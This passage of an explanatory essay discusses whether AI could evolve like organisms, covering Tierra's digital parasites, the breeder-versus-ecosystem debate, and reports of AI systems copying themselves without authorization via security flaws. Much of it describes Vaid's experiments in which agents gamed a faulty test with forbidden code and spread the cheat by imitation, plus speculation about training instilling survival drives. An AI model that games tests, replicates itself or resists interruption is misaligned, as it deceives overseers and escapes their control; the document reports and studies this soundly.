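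Selfish behaviour has already evolved in software. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory, and parasites soon appeared that used other programs' copying instructions to reproduce. Nobody had given them any goals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, adds that digital evolution also produces deception and arms races, but notes that researchers have kept these experiments inside sandboxes (closed computing environments). Tierra's programs were much too simple to want anything, so they are evidence only that selection can produce selfish traits in software, not that it will produce drives.

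The practical question is whether AI developers will keep the kind of control that farmers have over breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers have to judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but users who give it a million tasks should expect about ten disasters.

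Breeders may also select for a trait they don't want. In crowded cages, some of the hens that lay the most eggs can be ones that bully the others, so breeding from the best layers may produce more aggressive birds. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead bred from the groups that did best as a whole, and deaths fell sharply within a few generations. An AI developer who keeps whichever agent scores highest could make the same mistake if agents can score well at one another's expense.

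The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, points to another weakness in the comparison. Breeding animals never threatened people's control over them, but selecting AI for cognitive ability might. A new generation of AI could understand the controls on it better than the people who set them, which is not a risk with livestock.

Boudry thinks the danger is further off than the three researchers suggest. They reply by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorization. They acknowledge that this isn't yet a result of evolution. A feral population would also need a steady supply of computing power and would have to survive people's attempts to delete it. The researchers' main answer is that nobody should wait for certainty when the possible harm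 is so great. That argument supports taking precautions, but it doesn't make the ecosystem scenario more likely.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but too vague for regulators. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model, with measurable thresholds for when controls should apply.

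### How traits spread in training and between agents

Selection also operates inside a single model during reinforcement learning. A trait tends to become more common if attempts that show it score higher than others, much as in the covariance term of Price's equation. In December 2026 Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures behind such changes. Like *Physics of RL*, it predicts that varied training favours reward-seeking, which works in many environments.

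Unlike natural selection, most AI training today does not favor a survival drive. In an ordinary programming exercise, nothing the model does affects whether it keeps running, so trying to protect itself earns no extra reward. That could change if developers trained models on long tasks in which an interruption meant failure, and did not penalize them for avoiding interruptions.

Traits can also spread between agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents got programming tasks with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were forbidden to write code just to satisfy a test, but were allowed to stop and report the problem.

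Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. Of 68 that read a sentence saying the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read it. The pattern held for every OpenAI model Vaid tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

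Price's equation can describe behaviour that spreads by imitation, because an agent's descendants may include those that imitate it. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or by about 40% a round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

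The experiments also show a limit to the comparison with domestication. Other agents can copy a cheat even after it has been rejected, whereas an animal that a breeder rejects leaves no offspring. When an AI reviewer judged the work, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

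These results come from a situation that strongly favours cheating, since honest code could never pass. They also depend on the task, because all 3,055 agents followed the rule when Vaid ran the networks on a different problem. Cheating on a test is very different from trying to survive or dominate, though it shows that agents can pick up forbidden behaviour from one another.

Such behaviour could build up over many generations only if it persisted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the habit did not carry over. Nobody yet knows how much of it would persist if developers trained the next model on work that the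 system had accepted.
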